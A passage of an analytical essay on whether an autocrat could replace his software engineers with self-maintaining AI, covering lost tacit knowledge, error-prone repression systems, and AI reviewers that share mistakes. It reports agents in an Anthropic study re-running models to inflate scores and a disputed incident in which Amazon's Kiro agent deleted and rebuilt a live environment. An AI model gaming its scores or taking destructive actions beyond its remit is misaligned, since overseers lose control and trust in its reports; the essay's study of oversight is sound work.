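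Even the inventors of the atomic bomb underestimated the practical work. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

The Soviet Union tried to copy the American plutonium bomb from a detailed diagram and description that the spy Klaus Fuchs had supplied. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which contains a version of the 1995 article, the head of the Soviet project asked for 70 people and had to explain why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number, and his team had to repeat the American calculations and experiments. Britain had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos and wrote a manual from memory, but they had not taken part in every stage, and none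 knew how to make crucibles that could hold molten plutonium.

| Country | Start of programme | First test | Years | What it had from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | Nothing |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description of the American bomb |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | A manual and former Los Alamos staff |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known contact with weapon designers |
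| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Some Soviet data and training |

These times are an imprecise measure of the value of tacit knowledge, because the countries also had to produce the nuclear material and differed in money and urgency. MacKenzie and Spinardi add that some of the designers they interviewed had a reason to stress that their judgement was irreplaceable, since this was an argument against a ban on nuclear tests. All five countries succeeded, the later four apparently at their first test. Good documents and determined effort were enough, though the documents saved less time than the copiers had hoped.

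### Remaking Fogbank

The United States had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a secret material in the W76 warhead, which is carried on submarine missiles. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit of the programme to extend the warheads' life, found that the responsible agency had made the material in the 1980s but kept few records. Almost all the expert staff had since retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

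The agency recognised the risk in 2000 and planned to build a new factory early, practise in the pilot plant and consider a substitute material. The factory opened about a year late, and the pilot plant lost its funding for a time. The agency set the substitute aside, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems, and an emergency effort failed to fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year late. The trouble cost $69 million, including $24 million to keep an idle assembly plant ready and its technicians in practice.

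Poor management explains much of the delay, since GAO found that the late factory accounted for almost exactly the year lost. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads the audit as evidence of terrible management rather than missing expertise, but GAO also lists the lost knowledge among the reasons Fogbank was so risky. The staff's departure left the agency with a problem that needed years of careful work, and poor management wasted some of that time.

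By 2009, a government spokesman was saying that all the Fogbank issues were resolved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*. *Curating the Stockpile*, by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, argues that the recovery only required someone to make it a priority.

The explanation of the fault suggests that the missing knowledge may not have left with the staff. According to the popular-history site Historic Mysteries, the original material depended on an impurity that modern cleaning of the ingredients removed, and the original makers had not known that it mattered. If that account is right, rehiring them might not have produced the answer, because they had neither known nor recorded it. The old way of doing the work had kept the impurity in, and that process was lost when the factory was dismantled. The new team worked out the cause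 and ended up with better control of the product than the original makers had.

Software also has hidden dependencies of this kind. The garage door that reads the matcher's scores without anyone's knowledge works only as long as nobody changes those scores.

### Whether AI can hold the knowledge

AI might be able to do the remembering after the engineers leave. It can read all the code, every past change and every message the engineers wrote about them. Some evidence supports this. The compiler's documentation discussed at length the features that group B overlooked, so a more thorough reader might have found them. Bainbridge's argument rests on the limits of human memory and attention. A model with fixed weights does not lose skills through lack of practice, although retraining can erase some of them.

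Naur's claim that a theory cannot exist outside a person also looks weaker than it did in 1985. He argued that programmers have to recognise similarities that no set of rules can capture, and compared these to the similarities between human faces. Software now recognises faces by learning from millions of labelled pictures. It may therefore be able to learn other skills from examples, even if nobody can write them down. MacKenzie makes a related point about nuclear engineering, where machines that anyone can buy now do some of the work that once required craft skill. But Iraq bought many such machines before 1991 and still lacked skilled people, which is one reason its weapons programme had not succeeded by then.

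An AI maintainer's examples have to come from the records, which cover some kinds of knowledge far better than others. The code contains everything a program does, and its history usually shows when each line changed, but the reasons are recorded less consistently. Wang and colleagues, for instance, could not judge many suspicious AI repairs because the problem reports were too vague. Rereading the reports would not have settled these cases, which needed a decision from someone with authority over the software.

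In the metro example, an AI could find the line of code that ignores night-time matches. If the old footage survives, the AI could see the welding masks and make a good guess at the reason for that line, but the evidence is gone if the system deletes footage after a month. Records also tend to omit the repairs that engineers considered and rejected, so an AI may try them on the live system.

Even if the ministry asks the engineers to write everything down before they go, the documents may not capture everything the engineers know. Naur describes a monitoring system of about 200,000 lines whose fault-finders relied on the annotated code and their own familiarity with it, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. Engineers who expect to lose their jobs when the manual is finished also have a reason to leave something out. Recording them at work would capture some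 of what they could not or would not write, but only for the faults that occurred during the recording.

After the engineers leave, the AI writes the records, and later versions will learn any mistakes in them. In SlopCodeBench, where agents inherited code without the reasoning behind it, the code's structure deteriorated much as the compiler's did after group A left. An unattended system could keep better notes than those agents had, but it would still need a way to tell which notes were wrong.

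The Bun port is the best evidence for the AI side, but it is weak evidence about a system without engineers, because Bun's creator supervised the project and corrected Claude.

### The ratchet

Dismissing engineers can become harder to reverse every year. Some of them emigrate, retire or die, and those who remain fall out of practice. Meanwhile the AI keeps changing the system, so their knowledge of it goes out of date. Suppose a ministry dismisses 40 engineers, a tenth of those still available drop out each year, and the AI replaces a fifth of the remaining original code each year. After five years, about 24 of the engineers would still be available, and about a third of the original code would remain.

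| Years since dismissal | Engineers who could return | Share of the code they would recognise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 80% |
| 2 | 32 | 64% |
| 5 | 24 | 33% |
| 10 | 14 | 11% |

The rates are invented, and AI could make the right-hand column fall much faster. A port like Bun's replaces every line within days, though a faithful translation would preserve much of the design the engineers know.

The ministry's main difficulty is that it may not learn of its mistake until the later stages in this table, because dead programs keep running and their decay can go unnoticed. It may first notice the loss when it needs a major change, perhaps after years of apparently successful automation. By then the engineers who could return also have a grievance, so a ruler who dismissed them for being a risk has more reason to distrust them.

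Training replacements takes time too, and Naur would have them learn beside people who already understand the system. Los Alamos National Laboratory treats this as permanent work, and its magazine (2026) describes new ways of teaching weapons knowledge to the next generation and a research centre that preserves it. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) argues that the erosion of tacit knowledge is one of the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. A regime that dismissed its maintainers would erode the tacit knowledge behind its own machines, as he recommends doing for nuclear arsenals.

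The bomb programmes and Fogbank suggest that a state with money and competent scientists can rebuild lost expertise in several years. A new team could write new software while the old system ran, but whether the regime can wait the years this would take depends on what fails in the meantime.

A ruler who waits to dismiss his engineers will therefore have more capable AI and fuller records of how they worked. One who dismisses them early relies on AI that its own developers still supervise, and he may discover gaps in the records after the people who could fill them have gone. He could limit the risk by following Bainbridge's advice and having a few engineers make real repairs by hand every week. But they would then have regular access to the working system, which is the power he wanted to take away from them.

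## Whether repression can work with unreliable machines

A ruler who has dismissed the people who could repair his machines may be able to tolerate the faults, depending on what the machines get wrong. An automated force can punish innocent people, miss opponents, strike the ruler's own supporters, or stop working. The ruler may hardly care about one kind of failure and lose power because of another, so a single accuracy figure would not capture these differences.

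### Searching for rare opponents

Suppose a country of 10 million people has 10,000 active opponents. A surveillance system flags 95% of the opponents and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 9,500 opponents and 99,900 other people, so only about 9% of those flagged are opponents. The table shows what happens if drift damages the system in two ways.

| State of the system | Opponents flagged | Others flagged | Opponents among those flagged |
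|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9,500 | 99,900 | 8.7% |
| False alarms double | 9,500 | 199,800 | 4.5% |
| Detection falls from 95% to 50% | 5,000 | 99,900 | 4.8% |

Opponents make up nearly the same share of the people flagged in both cases. But when false alarms double, the system still finds 9,500 opponents, and the harm falls on the 100,000 extra innocent people it flags. When detection falls, the system misses 5,000 opponents instead of 500. Total alarms drop by only 4%, so the ruler might not notice.

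False alarms can also hide opponents if police have to investigate each one. If the police had time for 100,000 investigations and no way to prioritize them, they would reach about 8,700 opponents at the start and 4,500 after false alarms doubled. Automated punishment removes this limit, because software can lock the gates or freeze the bank accounts of all 209,300 flagged people without any investigation, if the ruler is willing to wrongly punish 2% of the population.

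In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that better technology cannot remove the choice between these errors. Lowering the threshold for calling someone risky catches more opponents but also more innocent people, and raising it does the reverse. The authors expect regimes to lower the threshold at sensitive moments and raise it abruptly when people become angry.

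They also concede that AI is much better at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects. If informers narrowed the search to 50,000 people, of whom 5,000 were opponents, the original system would flag 4,750 opponents and 450 others, so 91% of those flagged would be opponents. The rare-event problem is therefore worst for a regime that searches its whole population without human informers.

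### Whether people still gain by obeying

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argued that indiscriminate violence is counterproductive because it removes the reward for obedience. If soldiers are as likely to kill obedient villagers as rebels, villagers may be safer joining the rebels.

By that reasoning, deterrence depends on how much a person's risk rises when she becomes an opponent. In the example, false alarms raise an obedient person's risk from 1% to 2%, while an opponent's stays at 95%. Opposition is still nearly 50 times as dangerous as obedience, even though more than nine in ten of the people flagged are innocent. A ruler can tolerate many false alarms before obedience stops lowering a person's risk.

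The reward for obeying shrinks if the system scans everyone repeatedly. If an obedient person has a 2% risk of a false alarm each month, and errors are independent, they have a 22% chance of at least one in a year and a 70% chance in five years. Real errors are not independent, because a face matcher tends to confuse the same lookalikes every time. This spares most people but harms a few repeatedly. People also don't know the true error rates and have to judge from what happens to their neighbours.

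Evidence from the war in Chechnya suggests that indiscriminate violence does not always backfire. Russian artillery shelled Chechen villages at random times, without evidence of enemy movement. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, compared shelled villages with similar ones that were not shelled between 2000 and 2005. Insurgent attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others.

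The political science blog Duck of Minerva doubts that the shelling was random. If the gunners chose villages for a reason, that reason could also explain the difference in attacks. Siroky, in *Random or Retributive?*, accepts that violence briefly reduced attacks in the targeted places but does not think this makes it effective, because fighters might attack later or somewhere else.

The amount of violence may matter as well. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace, Part II* describes a study by the political scientist Yuri Zhukov of 35,130 incidents of government violence and 9,451 of rebel violence in Chechnya from 2000 to 2012. He checked his findings against data from 71 other countries. The study suggests that a government is worst off when it uses some repression but not enough, because it provokes people without breaking the rebels' capacity to fight. A system that wrongly locks up a few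 thousand people a year could leave a regime in that position.

Other researchers explain why a ruler might punish people without knowing what they have done. In *State of Repression* (2018), Lisa Blaydes argues that Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq punished whole communities partly because it knew too little about the individuals in them. JOP Blog's *Preventive Indiscriminate Repression* presents a model in which a dictator can gain by repressing everyone before an opposition has organised.

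Rozenas (2020), in *A Theory of Demographically Targeted Repression*, shows that when the threat of repression is so broad that people oppose the regime in self-defence, the regime may repress one visible group more harshly, even if it feels no hostility towards that group. This is probably because everyone else then feels safer and has less reason to resist. If so, the distribution of a machine's errors matters as much as their number. A face matcher that fails mainly on an isolated minority could be less dangerous to a ruler than a more accurate one whose errors are spread evenly across the population, including the families he relies on.

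### Striking the ruler's own side

Suppose the ruler depends on 100,000 officials, officers and businesspeople. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the system would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them, and drift could raise that to 2,000. Those who are arrested or have their accounts frozen would have a grievance and, unlike most citizens, may have the means to act on it.

The ruler could exempt them by giving the machines a list of people to ignore. But Farrell (2023) points out in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that a regime's domestic enemies are often frustrated minorities within the ruling class. The list would protect the people best placed to plot a coup, and anyone who could edit it could protect others. It would be safer to have a few trusted officials review the alarms about people on the list. These officials would need to judge people rather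 than repair software, but the ruler would again depend on their loyalty.

A ruler can arrest his own supporters and stay in power. Stalin's police arrested thousands of army officers in 1937 and 1938, and he ruled until he died in 1953. His officers had reason to believe that the arrests followed his wishes, which made other people more careful to please him. But if a software fault caused the arrests, people who learned of it would see that the ruler did not control his machines.

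### When the machines stop

An hour's outage during an uprising could bring down a regime, though an outage in a quiet month may do it little harm. Failures are also more likely during unrest, because people cover their faces and change their habits, alarms multiply, and opponents have the most to gain from sabotage.

Surveillance failed to keep order in Iran. Street cameras that used AI to detect women who broke the dress code did not stop them from going unveiled, and in January 2026 protests spread to all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. A regime that had replaced its human enforcers with machines would have had only the machines to rely on.

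Machines would not need much accuracy to terrorise a crowd. A drone ordered to fire at anyone in a closed square has to find the square, tell it apart from the streets where the ruler's own forces are, and keep flying, but it does not have to recognise faces. Decay in the recognition system would therefore weaken the regime's ability to pick out opponents long before it weakened its ability to terrorise. The regime would still need working navigation, communications and weapons.

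### Error-prone systems that states kept using

Governments have kept automated systems running despite large errors, sometimes for years. Two of the best-documented cases come from welfare offices in democracies. Both systems used crude fixed rules, so they show how much error officials will accept but not how fast a system degrades.

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to find fraud. It could spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, so people who had worked for only part of the quarter appeared to have hidden income. It sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as a sign of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed sum, plus interest. The state later reviewed 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone and found that 93% did not involve fraud.

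Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake on a larger scale. It divided a person's yearly income by 26 and compared the result with the benefits paid each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would credit her with A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she earned nothing, so the government would bill her. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people.

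Outsiders ended both systems. Michigan stopped letting the computer decide cases alone in 2015, after claimants sued, and agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022. Robodebt ran for more than three years despite press reports and a parliamentary inquiry, and the government that ran it won the 2019 election. The government gave way that November, when it conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. After voters elected a different government in 2022, a public inquiry found that officials had received legal advice as early as 2014 that the method would need a change in the law.

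Police in Xinjiang, in north-western China, used a platform for repression that combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits to pick out people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police's phone app and reported in 2019 that the app treated lawful behaviour, such as using a lot of electricity or avoiding the front door, as suspicious. According to one of the China Cables, leaked official documents that journalists published later that year, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them (64%) to "education and training", the official name for internment, and detained 706 as criminal suspects.

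Another of the leaked documents told officials to send people for this "training" if they could not rule out suspicion. Under this rule, the system's false alarms did not count as errors, so nobody had a reason to measure them. No court stopped the programme. In December 2019 the regional chairman announced that everyone in the centres had "graduated", but researchers found that the authorities had moved many detainees into prisons or factory work.

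A fourth case, from the war in Gaza, remains disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that an Israeli army system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army approved the system after checking a sample and finding it wrong about 10% of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been wrongly marked. Some officers described spending about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

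The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Because the army disputes the account, there is no confirmed date when the alleged use stopped. If the account is accurate, a state with skilled engineers knew the system's error rate and judged the errors acceptable, largely because they affected the other side's population.

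### What could end one in an autocracy

Michigan's claimants could go to federal court, and Australia's had lawyers who could demand the government's calculations. Where there are no courts, free press or elections, victims need another way to make the system a problem for the ruler.

During the pandemic, China's Health Code app gave each resident a green, yellow or red code that determined whether they could travel or enter public places. In 2022, when depositors in Henan province tried to travel to protest about their frozen bank accounts, officials turned their codes red. After a public outcry, city disciplinary authorities found that officials had done this to 1,317 depositors, and punished five officials. Public anger could correct an abuse, at least when the central government could blame local officials for it.

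The wider controls lasted nearly three years. In November 2022 protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no words to censor. The government eased most of the health restrictions on 7 December. Economic strain also pushed it to ease them, so it is hard to say how much of the change the protesters won. The government then detained or put pressure on some of the protesters. It kept its surveillance system and used it against people who had objected.

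Money may also limit repression. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on internal security in 2019, against an official military budget of 1,190 billion. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, thinks a slowing economy could make this hard to sustain. But automation could make a poor system cheap enough to keep. A ruler who pays thousands of police to chase false alarms notices the waste, but software that locks innocent people out of the metro costs him almost nothing.

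An autocrat is therefore most likely to abandon a faulty system when it threatens him personally, by provoking mass protests, angering people he needs or failing in a crisis. The errors may grow large before any of these happens. In the welfare cases, the errors themselves led to the systems being shut down, but only after years of complaints and litigation.

### Repression and the data AI needs

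Some researchers think autocracies will have worse AI because repression distorts the training data, a problem separate from maintenance. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem. People who fear punishment censor themselves, so the data a regime collects contain few honest examples of dissent, and a model trained on those data is poor at recognising dissent. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that a censorship model's accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political crises.

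Farrell describes a test in which Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a political-sensitivity model from an unnamed Chinese company. Training on more posts from the same censored source hardly improved accuracy. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly, because people there wrote things that Weibo users would not.

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) had made a similar argument without such data. As Farrell summarises it, officials in an autocracy distort any figures that affect their careers, and machine learning cannot correct this political problem. He also expects the self-confirming bias found in predictive policing to be worse where few people can openly criticise the results.

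Data from democracies may make up for what censorship removes from a regime's own data. Yang and Roberts (2023) warn in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that such data help to train AI for repression, and a language model trained on text from around the world will already have been trained on a great deal of uncensored speech. Law doubts that this is enough, because people inside China use puns and coded phrases that differ from the way people write abroad, and they invent new ones as censors learn the old ones. He advises Chinese speakers on foreign platforms to write plainly, so that censors can't learn coded phrases from their posts.

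A reader who replied to Farrell's post made the broader objection that the Communist Party has ruled since 1949 on reports from local officials and informers, so it may not need an accurate model of public opinion. That is a fair point about a regime with millions of members and officials, but a regime that had replaced them with software would no longer get their reports.

The ruler's ignorance may also matter less than it seems, because his opponents share it. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really a dictator’s dilemma?*, model a regime so repressive that neither the ruler nor the opposition can tell how popular he is. People who do not know how many others share their anger are less likely to risk a revolt. In an earlier version of the work, the researchers add that a ruler can exploit this by holding elections he controls, since a convincing win discourages challengers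 even if it is fraudulent. Silence can therefore protect him until an event shows people how many others agree with them, as the blank sheets of paper did in 2022.

The data problem is also much more serious for models that judge what people think than for models that identify them. People can quickly replace the words that censors look for, whereas a face matcher can learn from identity photographs that the government already holds.

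This may explain why the best evidence that AI helps an autocracy comes from facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied purchases of the technology by local police across China. It tested whether weather that makes protests more likely when there is unrest elsewhere in the country had less effect where police already had more facial recognition. Comparing places with and without the technology would be misleading, because police buy more of it after unrest.

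An increase of one standard deviation in the amount of AI that police had bought cut the effect of such weather by a quarter. The same increase in a combined measure of police purchases of AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half. AI that local governments had bought for other purposes made no such difference. Without extra controls, the estimate for AI alone is only weakly significant, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. But their results count against the view that bad data makes these tools useless to a dictator.

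The police in that study still relied on people after buying AI. They hired fewer officers in the year after the purchase, but a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks, where they could analyse the AI's output. Censorship also combines AI with human judgement. Law reports that AI scans posts and people judge the ambiguous ones, and that in surveillance systems China has exported, analysts review the alerts and adjust the software's sensitivity. Each decision by these reviewers can also become a new training label, including for phrases that nobody used a month earlier. A regime that dismissed them would lose its main way of keeping up with its opponents' language, and nobody has yet measured how well the machines repress people without them.

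## What could replace a loyal engineer

A ruler's trusted engineers judge whether a change is right using knowledge the system lacks, stop the system when it goes wrong, and repair faults that nobody planned for. Clerks with fingerprint readers can take over part of the judging, but they cannot tell whether a repair to the code is safe or what to do when accuracy falls. For those decisions, a ruler could turn to more AI models, outside contractors, a system that never changes, or a few engineers he trusts.

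### AI models that check one another

Suppose a repair program writes 1,000 wrong patches, and two AI reviewers each read all of them and miss 10%. If their mistakes are independent, the second reviewer catches 90% of the patches the first missed, and about 10 get through. If they miss the same patches, 100 get through and the second reviewer adds nothing.

Real reviewers probably fall in between. The middle column below assumes that all the models misread 50 of the patches in the same way and that each also misses another 50 at random.

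| Reviewers | Wrong patches missed if mistakes are independent | Missed if 50 mistakes are shared | Missed if all mistakes are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 53 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 | 100 |

In the middle column, a hundred more reviewers would still miss the same 50 patches, and the log would show unanimous approval for each.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistakes. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more of their wrong answers, as did pairs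 of more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company. More accurate AI reviewers would therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their remaining mistakes would be the same.

These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong, so they cannot replace the invented figures in the table. They matter most when a reviewer works out its own answer and compares it with the repair program's. Suppose the repair program has made a mistake on a problem that the reviewer would also get wrong half the time. If the reviewer chose at random among three wrong answers, it would approve the mistake in 17% of such cases. If its wrong answers matched the repair program's 60% of the time, it would approve the mistake in 30%.

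Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overrated models weaker than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. If a self-maintaining system let its current model grade the next one, the grades would be least reliable when the new model was an improvement.

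Voting does not remove the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes did not show which model to believe. Weaker models may also have lowered the vote's score, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole gap. Both studies used exam questions. A code reviewer can also run the program, which may expose some shared mistakes.

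### AI that repairs AI

An Anthropic study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, is strong evidence that AI can find repairs without expert direction. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, such as lying under pressure and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

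For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods the researchers selected kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. Experienced human researchers had proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one for all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

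A self-maintaining system would need this kind of repair when retraining weakens its refusals. But in the study, people provided the independent check by choosing the ten faults and reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each test before accepting it. When the agents trained against one test instead of several, the improvement did not carry over to other situations. And if a fault is new or rare and nobody has written a test for it, the agents have no target to train against.

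The automatic safeguards had gaps too. Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents and also checked their work for cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent had re-run the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the count leaves out any cheating that Claude did not recognise.

Another check rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Scores for following detailed instructions still fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check used 200 test prompts, too few to tell such drops from chance, so a method would have failed only if it lost more than about 11 to 13 points. Over many repairs, these unnoticed losses could add up, as in bio-creep.

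Software can also have the authority to stop a system, as automatic rollback does, but it is hard to decide when a stop would do more harm than the fault. Suppose an automated reviewer follows its instructions and grounds the ruler's drones during an uprising because their error rate has doubled. The ruler may lose power as a result, so he would probably want to make that decision himself, and would then need someone who could explain the alarm.

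### Amazon's disputed incidents

Amazon, which has tools like these and thousands of engineers, added a human check after one failure. The company denies that AI caused the failure.

According to Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, AWS engineers let the company's AI agent Kiro change a system without human intervention in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said the agent chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment. This caused a 13-hour interruption in parts of mainland China to a service that lets customers explore their costs. Three employees said a second Amazon AI tool had played a part in an earlier outage.

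Amazon called the involvement of AI a coincidence. It said the cause was a misconfigured role that gave the engineer wider access than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said that the interruption did not affect its computing, storage or database services and drew no customer inquiries, and that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false".

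On either account, the engineer's permissions were too wide. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. A limit written into ordinary code could also have prevented the deletion. An unattended system could enforce such a limit, provided someone had thought to set it.

A second dispute followed in March 2026, after Amazon's shopping site failed and more than 22,000 users reported problems. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relayed a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. An internal briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" to such changes, among other causes. Fortune (2026) reported that the Financial Times had seen two versions of the document, and that someone had removed the reference to AI before the meeting that discussed it.

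Amazon disputes most of this. It told Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, that it does not require senior approval for AI-assisted changes and that the meeting was a regular weekly review. Amazon also says that the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims, that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon did temporarily tighten its procedures in a 90-day "code safety reset", described in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*.

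If Amazon's version is right, the wiki is a small example of what could go wrong once an AI has only old records to consult. A person who knew the system well might have recognised the advice as out of date, but having a person involved wasn't enough here, because the engineer who received the advice followed it.

### Contractors who can leave

Foreign contractors have less reason than local engineers to side with protesters, but their own government can call them home, as happened with the Afghan air force in 2021. The US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR) counted 409 contracted mechanics in April and 101 in June, excluding those who worked on one type of Russian-made helicopter. Over the same period, the number of contractors for the American-made Black Hawk helicopter fell from 198 to 56. According to SIGAR (2021), 77% of the Black Hawks were ready to fly in April and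 May, and 39% in June.

The Taliban were advancing at the same time, and every type of aircraft was flying at least 25% beyond its recommended maintenance intervals. Afghans had no qualified mechanics at the two higher levels for the Black Hawk, but they had more than enough at every level for the AC-208, a light attack plane. The AC-208's readiness still fell from 93% to 63%, which suggests that the fighting also mattered. Either the extra flying wore the planes out, or the contractors had supplied something that isn't included in a count of mechanics, such as spare parts.

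Some Afghan crews also did better once the contractors stepped back. They took charge of equipment and worked more, and US advisers, who had predicted a decline, credited the crews with delaying it. Bainbridge would have expected this, since the crews were now getting practice.

SIGAR warned the Pentagon in January 2021 that the Afghan air force could not maintain its aircraft without American contractors, PBS later reported. In SIGAR's *Collapse of the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2022), a former Afghan general, Sami Sadat, says 60% of the Black Hawks were grounded within months. Afghans had been doing 95% of the maintenance on their older Russian-made Mi-17 helicopters, but at most 40% on other aircraft. US advisers had expected them to maintain the Mi-17s alone by 2019, but the switch to Black Hawks pushed self-sufficiency back to at least 2030. SIGAR considers the withdrawal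 of US troops and contractors the most important cause of the Afghan forces' collapse, but it also stresses lost morale and the loss of American air strikes.

Software contractors can work from another country, so a ruler might keep them longer than mechanics. But a government that can recall its mechanics can also order a software company to cut the connection or withhold an update. A contractor with remote access might be able to switch the system off, so the power to refuse the ruler would pass from his own engineers to a foreign state.

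### Systems that nobody changes

A ruler could avoid bad repairs by freezing the system, so that it installs no updates and never retrains. This would protect it from model collapse, forgetting, poisoned training data and faulty patches. Police could still add some new facts, such as a suspect's photograph on the watchlist, without altering the network.

A ruler who freezes the matcher gives up adaptation. At the rates in the reference-set example, where a tenth of the familiar traffic changes each year, a frozen matcher's accuracy falls from 95% to about 88% in three years. Retraining without review is better only if the errors it adds lower accuracy by less than the drift it corrects. A retraining loop that lost half a percentage point a month would fall to 77% over the same period. On these invented figures, freezing is the safer choice for a ruler who cannot check his updates. Testing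 the matcher on one set of human-verified cases before freezing it would show him its starting accuracy.

Freezing a system also preserves its existing faults. A frozen Patriot battery would have lost track of missiles each time it ran for a day without a restart. Security holes stay open, and opponents have more time to study a system that doesn't change. Worn-out cameras need replacements, which may produce images unlike those the network was trained on, and someone then has to unfreeze the software to adjust it.

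The best candidates are simple machines with no network connection and plenty of spares in storage, such as a drone that only has to reach a square and fire. A ruler who tolerates false arrests might also stop updating his surveillance system, but it would gradually lose track of opponents who learned what it misses.

### A few engineers he trusts

A small staff of engineers could do all three jobs, if the ruler can find people who are both skilled and loyal. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained why this is difficult in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). In their model, a ruler's close associate can betray him to an enemy. A competent associate is better at judging whether the enemy would win, and so whether betrayal would benefit him.

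Suppose that, with an insider's help, one in four plots against a ruler is strong and succeeds 80% of the time, while the others succeed 10% of the time. The insider gains 10 if a plot he joins succeeds, loses 10 if it fails, and gets nothing for staying out. A mediocre insider cannot tell strong plots from weak ones, so he expects any plot to have a 27.5% chance of success. Joining would lose him 4.5 on average, so he stays loyal. A competent insider recognises the strong plots and joins only those, expecting to gain 6 from each. These are also the plots most dangerous to the ruler.

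Egorov and Sonin conclude that weak and vulnerable dictators are especially likely to hire mediocre but loyal people. Threats do not solve the problem of disloyalty, because a ruler must survive a betrayal to punish it.

An engineer who is good with software isn't necessarily good at judging plots, but his job gives him some of the information he would need to judge them. An engineer who measures how many opponents the system misses, or sees that half the drones no longer respond, learns of the regime's weakness before almost anyone else. Good engineers can also find work abroad more easily, so a ruler has less to hold over them.

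Ashraf Ghani, Afghanistan's elected president, faced a similar choice. SIGAR reports that in 2021 he replaced almost all the army's corps commanders, appointed growing numbers of loyalists and sidelined young officers with close ties to the US military. A former interior minister said Ghani had begun to suspect that Washington wanted to remove him. SIGAR found that the constant changes weakened trust and the chain of command. So much else was going wrong that nobody can say how much difference better officers would have made.

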